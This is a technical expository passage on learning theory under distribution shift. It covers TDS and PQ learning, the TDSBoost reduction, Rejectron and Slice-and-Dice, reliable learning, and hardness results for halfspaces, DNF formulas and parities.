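In this example the rejection was justified. A TDS learner may also reject a harmless shift, but TDSBoost still gives a low rejection rate, because completeness requires the learner to accept at any node where the training and test points that reach it have the same distribution. The learner can keep rejecting only where the two distributions still differ, and there the hybrid argument can separate the training and test points further.

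### Majority votes without test labels

At a leaf where the TDS learner usually accepts, the algorithm can't rely on a single accepting run. Each run may fail with probability 0.01, and the grid can have a huge number of leaves, so some of the hypotheses would probably be bad. Without labelled test points, the algorithm can't identify them.

A majority vote solves this problem without identifying the bad hypotheses. Suppose a third of the hypotheses are bad, and the rest are good, meaning each has test error at most ε. If the vote is wrong on a point, at least half of all hypotheses are wrong there. Bad hypotheses account for at most a third, so at least a sixth of all hypotheses are good but wrong on this point. Averaged over the test distribution, the share of hypotheses that are good but wrong is at most ⅔ε. By Markov's inequality, this share can reach ⅙ on at most a fraction ⅔ε ÷ ⅙ =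 4ε of the test distribution, so the vote's test error is at most 4ε. The bound is smaller if fewer hypotheses are bad.

In the first paper on TDS learning, Klivans and colleagues used majority votes to reduce a learner's failure probability from 0.1 to any chosen δ, while its error grows from ε to 4ε. The amplified learner runs a complete TDS learner repeatedly on fresh samples, rejects if most runs reject, and otherwise outputs the majority vote of the accepted hypotheses. If the training and test distributions are equal, about 90% of the runs accept, so the amplified learner almost certainly accepts too. For soundness, about 10% of the runs may accept with a bad hypothesis. If this share stays below a sixth and at least half of the runs accept, then at most a third of the accepted hypotheses are bad, and the majority vote has error at most 4ε. With 400 runs, the failure probability is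 below 0.1%. In general, O(log(1/δ)) runs suffice.

TDSBoost starts with a failure probability of 0.01 and uses the vote only where the learner accepts in at least 94% of runs, so it has a wide margin for error. A TDS learner that fails more often can first be amplified in the same way.

### The error and the rejection rate

The balanced rules are randomized, so a test point reaches each leaf with some probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. The overall error is therefore the sum, over all leaves, of the probability that a test point reaches the leaf and gets a wrong prediction there. This is why the separate hypotheses combine into a good one. AdaBoost's reweighted distributions do not divide up the original test distribution in this way.

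The proof bounds the contribution from each kind of leaf. Suppose all the estimates, distinguishers and majority votes are good, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

If one kind of point rarely reaches a leaf, the probability that a point of that kind reaches it is at most ε/(T(T + 1)), allowing for estimation errors. There are at most T(T + 1)/2 leaves, so such leaves together add at most ε/2 to the rejection rate and at most ε/2 to the error.

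On the last level, the random walk leaves at most a fraction ε/2 of an equal mix of training and test points on the wrong side. Since each kind makes up half of the mix, at most a fraction ε of the training points end up on the left and at most a fraction ε of the test points on the right. These bounds hold even though some points stop at an earlier leaf. To show this, Long and Servedio imagine that a stopped point continues its walk by flipping coins with the right bias. The imagined walk obeys the same bound, and it includes every real walk that reaches the last level.

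When the learner usually accepts, the selector never abstains, and the majority vote is wrong on at most a 4ε fraction of the test points. The table shows how the bounds add up.

| Leaf | Selector g | Hypothesis h | Adds to rejection rate | Adds to error |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training points are rare | abstain | not used | ε/2 | 0 |
| Test points are rare | predict | label 1 | 0 | ε/2 |
| TDS learner usually accepts | predict | majority vote | 0 | 4ε |
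| Last level, left half | abstain | not used | ε | 0 |
| Last level, right half | predict | label 1 | 0 | ε |
| **Total** | | | **1.5ε** | **5.5ε** |

Klivans and colleagues state both totals as O(ε). Running the TDS learner with ε = 0.0018 gives a PQ learner with error and rejection rate at most 0.01. This increases the resources needed only polynomially if the TDS learner's resource use is polynomial in 1/ε.

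### The cost of the conversion

The reduction runs in polynomial time but is far too slow to use. If m = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and all constants are ignored, the number of levels is m² ln(1/ε), or about 4.6 million, and the grid has about 10¹³ nodes. A node just above the cutoff in step 1 receives fewer than one in 10¹⁵ of the points of one kind, so the algorithm must draw more than 10¹⁵ points to get one there. To find one distinguisher, it may have to try 1,000 places with about 1,000 sets of companions each, and check every candidate on about a million points. Each check of a point runs the TDS learner once, so one node may require about 10¹² runs.

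The hybrid argument guarantees a difference in acceptance probabilities of about 1/(1000m), not 1/m. The number of levels grows with the inverse square of this difference, so the factor of 1/1000 alone multiplies the number of levels by a million.

TDSBoost does much of this computation to cover the worst case. In the threshold example, every point stops within seven levels because the distinguisher is so good. But TDSBoost fixes T in advance from the smallest advantage that the hybrid argument allows, and T also sets the cutoff in step 1. Long and Servedio's *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* describes a version of their method in which points take larger steps where the weak rules are better. This version also stops early at nodes far from the centre, which reduces the number of nodes from about 1/γ⁴ to about 1/γ³. If that reduction carried over to TDSBoost, the grid in the calculation above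 would still have about 10¹⁰ nodes.

Using the finished PQ learner also takes a lot of computation. The distinguisher at each node runs the original TDS learner on a stored training sample, with the new point placed among m − 1 stored points. The hypothesis h and the selector must therefore contain the learner's code, so h is nothing like a halfspace even if the concept class contains only halfspaces. To label one new point, they may have to run the learner once per level, or 4.6 million times in the calculation above.

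Both functions are also randomised, so the same point may get a prediction on one occasion and an abstention on another. The guarantees are averages over this randomness and over the points. To apply them, one has to send each point through the grid once and read both the selector g and the hypothesis h from the leaf it reaches. If g and h took separate random routes, g might accept the point at one leaf while h labelled it at a leaf meant for abstaining.

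None of this affects the equivalence, which only concerns whether polynomial-time algorithms exist.

### Why the proof needs more than one training distribution

TDSBoost runs the TDS learner on the training points that reach a node. These points follow what Klivans and colleagues call a *truncated* version of the training distribution, so a guarantee that covers only Gaussian training data might not apply to them.

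At the top node, the training data are still Gaussian, so if the learner accepts, its hypothesis is good, and if it rejects, the hybrid argument gives a valid distinguisher. From the second level on, a distinguisher has removed some points from the training distribution, which is therefore no longer Gaussian, and neither soundness nor completeness applies. For example, a TDS learner that only has to handle Gaussian training data is allowed to reject whenever its training sample does not look Gaussian. Below the top node, such a learner could reject every test set, even one with exactly the same distribution as the training points at that node. Its decision would not depend on the test points, so there would be no difference in acceptance probabilities from which to build a distinguisher.

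Truncating only the test distribution, with the training distribution unchanged, also doesn't help. The learner would then compare test points from one region with training points from the whole space. It could reject because of this difference alone, and completeness would not require it to accept in any region smaller than the whole space. Klivans and colleagues leave open whether a different reduction works for a fixed training distribution.

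The proof extends to some restricted families of training distributions. In a remark after the theorem, Klivans and colleagues point out that truncation only removes points or makes them rarer. Any property that holds for every training point therefore still holds at every node. For example, if all the training points lie within a ball of radius 10, so do those that reach any node. A TDS learner that works for all training distributions inside the ball is then enough to build a PQ learner for those distributions.

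The most important property of this kind is a *margin*. For a homogeneous halfspace with direction w, the margin of a point x is |w · x| divided by the product of the lengths of w and x, which measures how far the direction of x is from the hyperplane. Many learning algorithms for halfspaces run faster if every training point has a margin of at least some fixed value, such as 0.1. Truncation cannot move a point closer to the hyperplane, so the condition still holds at every node. A TDS learner for halfspaces that needs such a margin gives a PQ learner that needs the same margin, so hardness results for PQ learning with a margin carry over to TDS learning.

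Truncation usually does not preserve properties of the distribution as a whole. It can shift the mean away from zero, make a symmetric distribution lopsided, or cut out the middle of a single-peaked distribution and leave two separate clusters. The proof cannot assume that the regions have a convenient shape, because they depend on the TDS learner's verdicts, which can be complicated. Most efficient TDS algorithms rely on such properties of the whole distribution, so the reduction does not turn them into PQ learners.

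## What happens when only some of the test points are out of distribution?

In early 2020, most new lung scans presumably looked like those from earlier years, and only some showed the new disease. We can model such a test set by drawing each point from the training distribution with probability 1 − α and otherwise from another source, which may be adversarial. We call points from the training distribution *ordinary* and the rest *foreign*. The same rule labels both kinds, but the learner knows neither α nor which points are foreign.

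### What a PQ learner guarantees for a mixture

Ordinary test points have the same distribution as training points, so the selector rejects at most a fraction η of them. Even if it also rejects every foreign point, it rejects at most α + (1 − α)η of the test distribution.

For the mistakes, let a be the probability that the learner accepts and mislabels an ordinary point, and let b be the same probability for a foreign point. The accuracy condition of PQ learning then becomes

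(1 − α)a + αb ≤ ε,

so a is at most ε/(1 − α) and b is at most ε/α. The table gives the bounds for ε = η = 0.01.

| | Bound | α = 0.2 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary points that the learner rejects | η | 1% | 1% |
| All test points that it rejects | α + (1 − α)η | 20.8% | 1.99% |
| Ordinary points that it accepts and mislabels | ε/(1 − α) | 1.25% | 1.01% |
| Foreign points that it accepts and mislabels | ε/α | 5% | 100% |

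If one test point in a hundred is foreign, the last bound is vacuous, and a PQ learner may accept and misclassify every foreign point. In the threshold example with all training labels 0, suppose the foreign points lie in [2, 3] and have label 1. A learner that accepts everything and predicts 0 then has a test error of 1%, which the definition permits.

To keep b below 5% when α is 0.01, the learner needs ε = 0.0005. With the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, lowering ε this far while keeping η at 0.01 takes roughly 20 times as many training points, and even more unlabelled test points. A user who can sample the foreign source separately can reduce the number of points needed by giving the learner a test sample in which half the points are foreign. Then α is ½ and b is at most 2ε, however rare foreign points are in practice.

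A rejection is also weaker evidence that a point is foreign when foreign points are rare. Suppose the selector rejects every foreign point. If α is 0.2, ordinary points make up at most 4% of the rejections, but if α is 0.01, they may make up half.

The rejection rate gives a lower limit on α. If the selector abstains on a fraction R of the test distribution, then R ≤ α + (1 − α)η, so α is at least (R − η)/(1 − η). For η = 0.01 and R = 0.1, at least 9% of the test points are foreign. The rejection rate gives no upper limit, because the selector may accept foreign points.

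These bounds assume that the ordinary points are a representative sample of the training distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example where this fails. A classifier learns which mushrooms are edible from training data containing 100 equally common species. The test set contains ten equally common species, nine old and one new. The total variation distance is 0.91, but a selector that never rejects training points can reject only the new species, which is 10% of the test set. If η is 0.01 instead of 0, the selector may also reject all of one old species, which makes up only 1% of the training distribution but 10% of the test set.

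### How little it takes for a TDS learner to reject

A TDS learner may reject the whole test set whenever α > 0, unless the foreign source equals the training distribution. It must reject if ε is below α/2 and the training data do not determine the label of any foreign point, as in the threshold example. In that case, with α = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, it discards the 80% of test points that are ordinary, while a PQ learner keeps at least 99% of those points.

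Early TDS algorithms could reject because of far fewer foreign points. Many of them compare the moments of the test sample, which are averages of products of up to k coordinates, with those of the training distribution. A few distant points can change a moment a great deal. For example, the fourth moment of a one-dimensional standard Gaussian is 3. If three test points in 10,000 lie at distance 10 from the origin, they add 0.0003 × 10⁴ = 3 to the sample's fourth moment, which doubles it.

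Goel and colleagues note that a moment-matching test of degree k can reject a test distribution whose total variation distance from the training distribution is only ε/d^O(k). If the exponent is k, then with d = 100, k = 2 and ε = 0.01, this distance amounts to one out-of-distribution point in a million. Those points could raise the test error by at most one in a million, so rejecting the test set has no useful effect on accuracy.

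A tolerant TDS learner must accept whenever the distance is at most θ, so it avoids this problem by accepting the mixture when θ is at least α. But its error bound then grows by at least θ, so for α = 0.2 it may mislabel every foreign point.

### Abstaining and detecting foreign points are different tasks

A selector only has to abstain where the hypothesis would make too many mistakes. It doesn't have to identify out-of-distribution points, so it may accept even distant ones, such as those in [2, 3] when the threshold is at 0.3.

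In other cases, no selector could recognise the foreign points. If they are uniform on [0, 1] and the training points are uniform on [−1, 1], a foreign point is indistinguishable from an ordinary point in [0, 1]. Kalai and Kanade point out that such points need no special treatment. Their density is at most twice the training density everywhere, so a hypothesis that is accurate on the training distribution has at most twice the error rate on them.

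If the two distributions were known, there would be a simple selector, which Goldwasser and colleagues describe. It rejects x if x is more than 1/η times as likely under the test distribution as under the training distribution. The rejected region then has training probability below η, and on the rest the test error is at most 1/η times the training error. For a mixture, let r be the number of times more likely x is under the foreign source than under the training distribution. The selector rejects if

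1 − α + αr > 1/η.

With η = 0.01, this means r > 496 for α = 0.2 and r > 9,901 for α = 0.01. The rarer the foreign points are, the larger r must be before this selector rejects them.

An algorithm can't learn these ratios in general. Goldwasser and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, the training and test points are both drawn uniformly from the same large finite set. In the second, the training points come from a random half of the set and the test points from the other half. The samples look alike until some point repeats, which takes on the order of the square root of the set's size in draws. For strings of 100 bits, that is about 10¹⁵ draws.

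A PQ learner with fewer points can't tell whether all test points are foreign or none are. It must accept nearly all of them when none are foreign, so it also accepts nearly all of them when they all are. Its labels are still accurate in both cases, because the guarantee covers every test distribution. PQ learning is therefore possible with far less data than detection would take.

A selector may also have to be more complicated than the rules in the concept class. Kalai and Kanade give an example with homogeneous halfspaces in the plane. The training points are u and −u, each with probability ½, and half of the test points are v or −v, where v points in another direction. The labels of ±u don't determine the labels of ±v, so the selector has to accept ±u and reject nearly all of the test points at ±v. No homogeneous halfspace can do this, because every line through the origin puts u and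 −u on opposite sides. Kalai and Kanade therefore first divide the points by predicted label. The part with label 1 then contains only one of ±u and one of ±v, which a halfspace can separate.

### How the reduction divides a mixture

TDSBoost, Klivans and colleagues' reduction that turns a TDS learner into a PQ learner, also treats foreign points differently depending on whether the learner can label them. In one example, the training points are uniform on [−1, 1] and the threshold is 1.5, so every training label is 0. Of the test points, 80% are ordinary, 10% are uniform on [−3, −2], and 10% are uniform on [2, 3]. The learner can infer from the training data that every point to the left has label 0, but it can't determine the labels on the right. The TDS learner again takes 1,000 test points and rejects if more than 20 lie to the right of the largest training point.

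About 100 points lie there, so the learner rejects. Suppose that the reduction finds the same distinguisher as before, which rejects points to the right of the training data. This distinguisher accepts all training points and 90% of the test points. After balancing, 10/19 of the ordinary points and 10/19 of the points from [−3, −2] go right, while all points from [2, 3] go left. The learner finds no uncertain points at the right node, so it accepts and correctly predicts 0.

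At the left node, the points from [2, 3] make up 19% of the test points, so the learner rejects again. Their share grows to 34%, 57% and 81% over the next three steps to the left. After nine steps, so few training points remain that the algorithm abstains. The final selector rejects the foreign points in [2, 3] and accepts those in [−3, −2], although both groups are equally far from the training data.

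Suppose only 1% of the test points lie in [2, 3]. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten of them and hardly ever more than 20, so the learner accepts at the first node. The reduction never searches for a distinguisher, and the hypothesis mislabels every point in [2, 3]. This is the case in which ε/α gives no protection, since the learner here has ε = 0.04.

### An adversary who replaces test points

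Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a guarantee for test points that don't come from any fixed distribution. The learner first fits a hypothesis h to n labelled training points. Nature then draws n test points from the training distribution, and an adversary replaces any number of them. The adversary knows the true rule, the hypothesis, all the points and the learner's code. The learner sees the altered set but doesn't know which points are new, and chooses where to abstain.

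With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every set that the adversary could produce. The learner accepts and mislabels at most εn of the test points, and it rejects at most ηn of the points that the adversary left alone, where

η = (1/n) · ((2v/ε) · log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))

and v is the VC dimension. If the adversary replaces αn points, at most a fraction ε/α of them can be accepted mistakes, as in the mixture. For thresholds, where v = 1, getting both ε and η down to 0.01 takes about 400,000 points of each kind. With ε = 0.0005 and the same η, it takes about 10 million.

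The algorithm is again Rejectron, which abstains on test points where alternative rules that fit the training data differ from h. It stops only when h can be wrong on at most εn of the remaining test points, no matter how the adversary chose them.

The limit on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training point. It uses at most 1/ε alternative rules, because each one removes more than εn test points. The adversary can influence which rules these are, but they always come from the concept class. The original test points have the same distribution as the training points, so it is unlikely that any choice of so few rules would accept all n training points and reject many of the n original test points. The limit still holds if the adversary adds correctly labelled training points, as long as the n original ones remain.

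Goel and colleagues extend their efficient PQ algorithms for halfspaces and other classes to handle the same adversary when the labels are noise-free and the training distribution is, for example, Gaussian. Their method of removing outliers doesn't require the test points to be independent.

### The letter experiments of 2020

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm on EMNIST, a standard collection of handwritten characters. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t). Each of two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them ordinary lower-case letters. In the natural test set, the other half were capitals of the same eight letters, and the correct label was the letter regardless of case.

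For the adversarial test set, an imagined attacker found one image of each letter that a classifier got wrong. He made 3,000 copies of each image, changing the brightness of a single pixel in each copy by at most 4 steps out of 256. Any one copy looks like an ordinary letter, and only the number of copies is suspicious. A method that uses only the training data to decide where to abstain can't detect this repetition.

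The simplified algorithm trained one classifier to recognise letters and another to tell training images from test images. It abstained on images that the second classifier scored as likely test images. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with random forests and neural networks, and varied the cutoff score for abstaining. On both test sets, with a suitable cutoff, the algorithm rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the test images it accepted. They show these results as curves and don't give exact rates.

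For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data when to abstain. It rejected 21.08% of ordinary letters and had an error rate of 0.02% on them. On the natural test data, it rejected 45.89% and had an error rate of 0.81%. On the adversarial data, it rejected 24.04% and had an error rate of 76.78%. This last error rate presumably refers only to the altered letters, since half of the adversarial test set was ordinary letters, which the network seldom got wrong.

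The experiments support using unlabelled test points to guard against repeated errors, but they don't cover rare outliers, since half the points in each test set were foreign. The simplified algorithm also behaves more like a detector of foreign points than PQ learning requires. It doesn't use the labels to decide which points to reject, so it may reject a capital letter that the classifier would have recognised.

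### Sequences of actions

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to an agent that imitates an expert over many steps. The agent sees the expert's situations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's situations in a test environment, where actions have different effects. It learns a policy for choosing actions and a rule for when to stop. As in PQ learning, there are two requirements. The agent must rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it must perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

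Their algorithm compares the policy with a few alternatives that also fit the expert's training actions, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. Suppose the expert's policy is deterministic and belongs to a known finite class Π. With n runs from each environment, the stopping rate in training is of order √(log|Π|/n), up to logarithmic factors. The extra cost in the test environment, as a fraction of the largest possible cost of a run, has the same bound. The length of a run affects these bounds only through that largest cost and the size of Π.

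The agent may stop more often in the test environment than in training. The increase is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the sequences of situations that the expert meets in the two environments. If only a share α of the expert's test runs differ from training runs, the stopping rate rises by at most α. After a large shift, the agent may stop in nearly every run.

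The experiments used an approximate version of the algorithm that hands control to the expert instead of stopping. In a pendulum swing-up task, the test pendulum was 40% heavier than the training one. Handing over recovered 99.8% of the performance that the imitating policy had lost relative to the expert, and the agent handed over in only 2.4% of training runs. In a walking task with motors at 40% of their normal torque, handing over recovered 51%. When the only change was a single shove at the start, it recovered nothing, because the later situations resembled those from training.

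## How hard are both tasks when nothing is assumed about the training distribution?

PAC learning and agnostic learning, which involve no distribution shift, are reference points for the difficulty of PQ and TDS learning. *PAC* (probably approximately correct) *learning* is the realizable case, in which the learner must find a hypothesis with error at most ε. In *agnostic learning*, the hypothesis may have at most ε more error than the best rule in the class. Halfspaces can be PAC learned in polynomial time, because linear programming finds a halfspace that fits the data. Learning them agnostically is much harder, because there may be no halfspace that fits.

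PQ and TDS learning are both at least as hard as PAC learning. If the training and test distributions are equal, a TDS learner must accept, so its hypothesis has error at most ε. A PQ learner's hypothesis has error at most ε + η in this case, even if it is wrong on every point where the selector abstains. The 2020 PQ algorithm Rejectron shows that PQ learning is no harder than agnostic learning by an algorithm that outputs a rule from the class.

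### The search inside Rejectron

The computationally demanding step in each round of Rejectron is finding a rule c that agrees with the hypothesis h on every training point but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test points as possible.

To find c, Goldwasser and colleagues build an artificial data set. The training points keep their labels, and each remaining test point gets the opposite of the label that h predicts. They copy each training point enough times that a single training error outweighs disagreement with h on all the test points. Rejectron then calls a subroutine for *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which finds the rule in the class with the fewest errors on a data set. A rule is wrong on a relabelled test point exactly when it agrees with h there, so among the rules with the fewest training errors, ERM picks one that disagrees with h on the most test points.

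In the threshold example, all training labels are 0 and the 1,000 test points are split between [0, 1] and [2, 3]. If h predicts 0 everywhere, all the test points get label 1. The best threshold lies just to the right of the largest training point. It makes no training errors but errs on the roughly 500 test points in [0, 1]. Rejectron abstains to the right of this threshold. In the second round, no threshold that fits the training points contradicts h on any remaining test point, so the algorithm stops.

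The original problem had no label noise, but the relabelling created some, since no threshold fits the artificial data. On the line, an algorithm can still find the best threshold by trying them all. In d dimensions, hyperplanes can divide N points in about Nᵈ ways, and finding the halfspace with the fewest errors is NP-hard. Klivans and colleagues point out that ERM is NP-hard even for very simple classes, and that Rejectron needs it even if the training distribution is Gaussian.

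Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version that ignores the training labels. It searches for two rules that agree on the training points and differ on many test points, so it needs ERM for the richer class of disagreements between pairs of rules.

Rejectron is slow because ERM is hard, but this does not prove that PQ learning is hard, since another algorithm might avoid the search. In 2021, Kalai and Kanade determined how much of that search is necessary.

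### Reliable learning

Their equivalence between PQ learning and *reliable learning* gives the answer. They had defined reliable learning earlier, with Yishay Mansour. A *positive* reliable learner receives points x with arbitrary labels y from a single distribution. Consider the rules in the class that never give label 1 to a point with label 0, and let opt be the smallest probability with which such a rule misses a label of 1. The learner must output a hypothesis h that satisfies two conditions with high probability:

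- **False positives:** Pr[h(x) = 1 and y = 0] ≤ ε.
- **False negatives:** Pr[h(x) = 0 and y = 1] ≤ opt + ε.

A spam filter, for example, should almost never discard a genuine message, and should catch nearly as much spam as the best rule in the class that never discards one. A *negative* reliable learner avoids false negatives instead, and reliable learning requires both abilities. The class must contain the constant rules 0 and 1 so that, for each kind of mistake, some rule always avoids it.

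Reliable learning is no harder than agnostic learning. Kalai and Kanade suggest practical approximations, such as training an ordinary classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives or predicting 1 only where the classifier is most confident.

### From reliable learning to PQ learning

Rejectron's artificial data set has noise in both directions, because some test points change from 0 to 1 and others from 1 to 0. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, first divides the points by predicted label, so that each part has noise in only one direction:

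1. Learn a classifier c from the training data. It supplies all the final predictions.
2. Take the region where c predicts 0. If it contains almost no training points, abstain on all of it. Otherwise mix equal numbers of training and test points from the region. The training points keep their true labels, and every test point gets label 1.
3. Run the positive reliable learner on this mixture, and abstain wherever its hypothesis gives label 1.
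4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the test points that remain. Stop when the hypothesis gives label 1 to less than a fraction ε/2 of them, or when they make up at most a fraction ε of the test distribution.
5. Treat the region where c predicts 1 in the same way, with the labels exchanged and the negative reliable learner.

The algorithm rejects few training points because most training points in the region have label 0, and the reliable learner gives label 1 to very few of those. The other training points in the region are points that c mislabels, which are rare on the training distribution.

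Accuracy follows from comparing the reliable learner with the true rule f on the mixture. The rule f has no false positives, because it labels every training point correctly and every test point has label 1. The reliable learner must therefore give label 1 to nearly as many test points as f does, and f gives label 1 to exactly the test points that c gets wrong. So as long as c is wrong on a substantial share of the remaining test points, the reliable learner must find a region of about that size to reject. The rejected points need not be the ones c gets wrong, but the algorithm can stop only when few wrong predictions are left.

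Each round removes at least a fraction ε/2 of the remaining test points, so (2/ε) ln(1/ε) rounds are enough. For ε = 0.01, this is about 920 rounds, and because the rejections from all rounds add up, the reliable learner's error can be at most about five in a million.

### From PQ learning to reliable learning

The reverse reduction turns label noise into distribution shift. It uses a PQ learner to build a positive reliable learner, which has to handle arbitrary labels. Kalai and Kanade give the PQ learner the points with label 0 as its training sample and the points with label 1, without their labels, as its test sample. They also mix some training points into the test sample so that the predictions are accurate on both. The final hypothesis outputs 0 where the PQ learner predicts 0, and 1 where it predicts 1 or abstains.

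PQ learning requires a rule that fits all the training labels. Let c* be the best rule without false positives. It gives 0 to every point with label 0, so it fits the training sample perfectly, and the PQ guarantee applies as if c* were the true rule.

A false positive is a training point on which the PQ learner abstains or wrongly predicts 1, and the PQ learner's guarantee makes both rare. A false negative is a test point on which the PQ learner predicts 0. Either c* is also 0 there, which happens with probability opt, or the PQ learner accepted the point and predicted a different label from c*, which is also rare.

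The training distribution in this reduction contains only the points with label 0. It can look like anything, even if the original points were Gaussian, so the PQ learner has to be distribution-free.

### Conjunctions and DNF formulas

A *conjunction* is an AND of conditions on individual bits, such as "x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0". Conjunctions are easy to PAC learn. The learner collects every condition that holds for all points with label 1 and joins them with AND. The result has no false negatives on the sample and as few false positives as possible. This also solves half of the reliable learning problem, but the other half, avoiding false positives, is hard.

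A *DNF formula* is an OR of conjunctions, called terms. In the 1984 paper that introduced PAC learning, Leslie Valiant asked whether polynomial-size DNF formulas can be learned efficiently. Kalai and Kanade observe that a positive reliable learner for conjunctions would make this possible.

Suppose a formula with s terms labels the data, and half the points have label 1. Each term on its own gives label 1 only to points that the formula also labels 1, so it has no false positives. Every point with label 1 satisfies at least one term, so some term covers at least 1/s of these points. The reliable learner does not know this term, but it must do nearly as well. The accuracy of its hypothesis is therefore at least

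½ + 1/(2s) − 2ε.

With ten terms and ε = 0.01, this is 53%. If one label is noticeably more common than the other, always predicting the common label also beats chance. Boosting can turn this small advantage into an accurate classifier, because the reliable learner works on every reweighted version of the data.

Together with the reduction from reliable learning, this shows why conjunctions are hard for a PQ learner. In that reduction, the training sample consists of points with label 0 and the test sample of points with label 1. The learner has to find a large group of test points that some conjunction covers without covering any training points, because the labels of those test points might all be 1. An algorithm that could find such groups efficiently could be used to learn DNF formulas.

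### Halfspaces

The same argument works for an intersection of k halfspaces, which labels a point 1 only if it lies in all of them. Every point with label 0 lies outside at least one halfspace, so some halfspace excludes at least 1/k of these points and no points with label 1. A reliable learner for halfspaces must find a hypothesis that does nearly as well, and its accuracy on balanced data is again at least ½ + 1/(2k) − 2ε.

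This is better than chance when k is below 1/(4ε). A reliable learner with error 0.01 therefore gives an algorithm for intersections of up to 24 halfspaces, and this limit grows in proportion to 1/ε. By contrast, PAC learning a single halfspace takes polynomial time for any ε.

The difficulty remains even with a margin. Any conjunction is also a halfspace. For example, "x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1" is equivalent to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5, and the sum of two bits always differs from 1.5 by at least 0.5. Adding a coordinate that is always 1 makes the halfspace homogeneous, and every point then has a margin of at least about 1/(2d^1.5), which is 0.0005 for d = 100. A PQ learner for halfspaces whose running time is polynomial in d, 1/ε and the inverse of the margin would therefore learn conjunctions, and hence DNF formulas. Because the margins in this argument shrink as d grows, it does not rule out an efficient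 learner for a fixed margin such as 0.1.

### Parities

A *parity* is a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of the input bits in some unknown set are 1. Parities are the standard example of a class that is easy to learn from perfect labels and seems very hard to learn from noisy ones. Gaussian elimination finds a parity that fits noiseless data, but nobody knows an efficient algorithm for learning parities when some labels are randomly flipped. The security of several cryptographic systems depends on there being no such algorithm.

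PQ learning of parities is nevertheless easy. Adding two points bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, adds their labels in the same way. Suppose 1100 has label 1 and 0110 has label 0. Their sum 1010 must have label 1, but the two points do not determine the label of 1000. Kalai and Kanade's algorithm predicts on every sum of training points and abstains on the rest. It makes no mistakes on any test distribution and, like the learner for thresholds, requires no access to the test points.

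It also rejects few points from the training distribution. Among n + 1 points from that distribution, at most d can fail to be a sum of some of the others. By symmetry, the probability that a new point is not a sum of some of the n training points is at most d/(n + 1). For d = 100, the average rejection rate is below 1% with 10,000 training points.

The corresponding reliable learner shows why one-sided noise is much easier to handle here. It predicts 0 on all sums of points with label 0, and 1 elsewhere. A parity without false positives must also be 0 on those sums, so wherever such a parity predicts 1, the learner does too. If random noise affects both labels, sums of the points with label 0 soon include every point, and the learner predicts 0 everywhere. This meets the definition of reliable learning because the constant 0 is then the only parity without false positives. An agnostic learner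 would still have to find the hidden parity under the same noise.

PQ learning is easier than agnostic learning if parities with noise are hard to learn, and it is harder than PAC learning if DNF formulas are hard to learn. For majority functions, which output the more common value among a chosen set of bits, Kalai and Kanade cite a reliable learner that runs in time exponential in roughly √d, while the agnostic algorithms known in 2021 took time exponential in d.

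### The first hardness results for TDS learning

Before 2026, this evidence applied only to PQ learning, and an efficient distribution-free TDS learner for halfspaces remained possible, with or without a margin.

The 2026 reduction by Klivans and colleagues rules out efficient distribution-free TDS learning of halfspaces unless several other problems are also easy. An efficient TDS learner for halfspaces gives an efficient PQ learner, which in turn gives a reliable learner. Boosting then turns the reliable learner into an algorithm for learning intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces. Because the reduction preserves margins, a TDS learner for halfspaces with a margin similarly gives an algorithm for learning DNF formulas. These are the first hardness results for distribution-free TDS learning of such basic classes. Klivans and colleagues conclude that efficient TDS learning needs assumptions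 about the training distribution even for simple classes.

TDS learning remains easier than testable learning, which has no distribution shift but allows noisy labels. A testable learner may reject only if its data violate the assumption it checks. Without an assumption, it can never reject, so the task is the same as agnostic learning. A distribution-free TDS learner can still reject, and its labels are noise-free. Parities are therefore easy for TDS learners but apparently hard for distribution-free testable learners.

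### How strong is the evidence?

The NP-hardness results for intersections of halfspaces apply only to learners that must output a hypothesis of a particular form. The reductions above produce votes and branching programs that contain the code of other learners, so a useful hardness result must cover every form of hypothesis. *Learning Functions of Halfspaces* (Alman, Patel and Servedio, 2026) lists such results separately, and they all rest on unproved assumptions, either from cryptography or about random instances of a problem.

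For halfspaces, the strongest evidence of hardness comes from cryptography. Klivans and colleagues cite results that, under suitable cryptographic assumptions, learning an intersection of polynomially many halfspaces takes time exponential in some power of d. The corresponding ε is one over a polynomial in d, so under these assumptions no distribution-free TDS learner for halfspaces can run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε. The assumptions also rule out a running time of d raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), which the first TDS algorithms achieved for Gaussian training data.

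The cryptographic results are less informative when ε is fixed, because the intersection then has a fixed number of halfspaces. According to *Learning Intersections of Two Margin Halfspaces under Factorizable Distributions* (2025), the known hardness results require the number of halfspaces to grow with the dimension. For example, they do not rule out a TDS learner with running time d^(1/ε), which is polynomial for every fixed ε.

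For DNF formulas, there is further evidence of hardness from random k-SAT. A random k-SAT formula with many clauses almost certainly has no solution, but it seems hard to certify this efficiently. Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved in 2016 that an efficient DNF learner would make efficient certification possible. The survey *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026) still gives this as the obstacle to learning DNF formulas from random examples.

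The other kind concerns *local pseudorandom generators*, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) shows that if suitable generators exist, then for every fixed power t there are DNF formulas with a constant number of terms that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from dᵗ examples. The negation of a formula with s terms is an intersection of s halfspaces, so the result also applies to intersections of halfspaces. Under the same assumption, no single power of d is enough data for an efficient TDS learner at every fixed ε.

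The evidence of hardness is weakest for an intersection of just two halfspaces, where there is no comparable conditional proof, only a long history of failed attempts to learn it. The basic obstacle is that the learner cannot tell which halfspace excludes a point with label 0.

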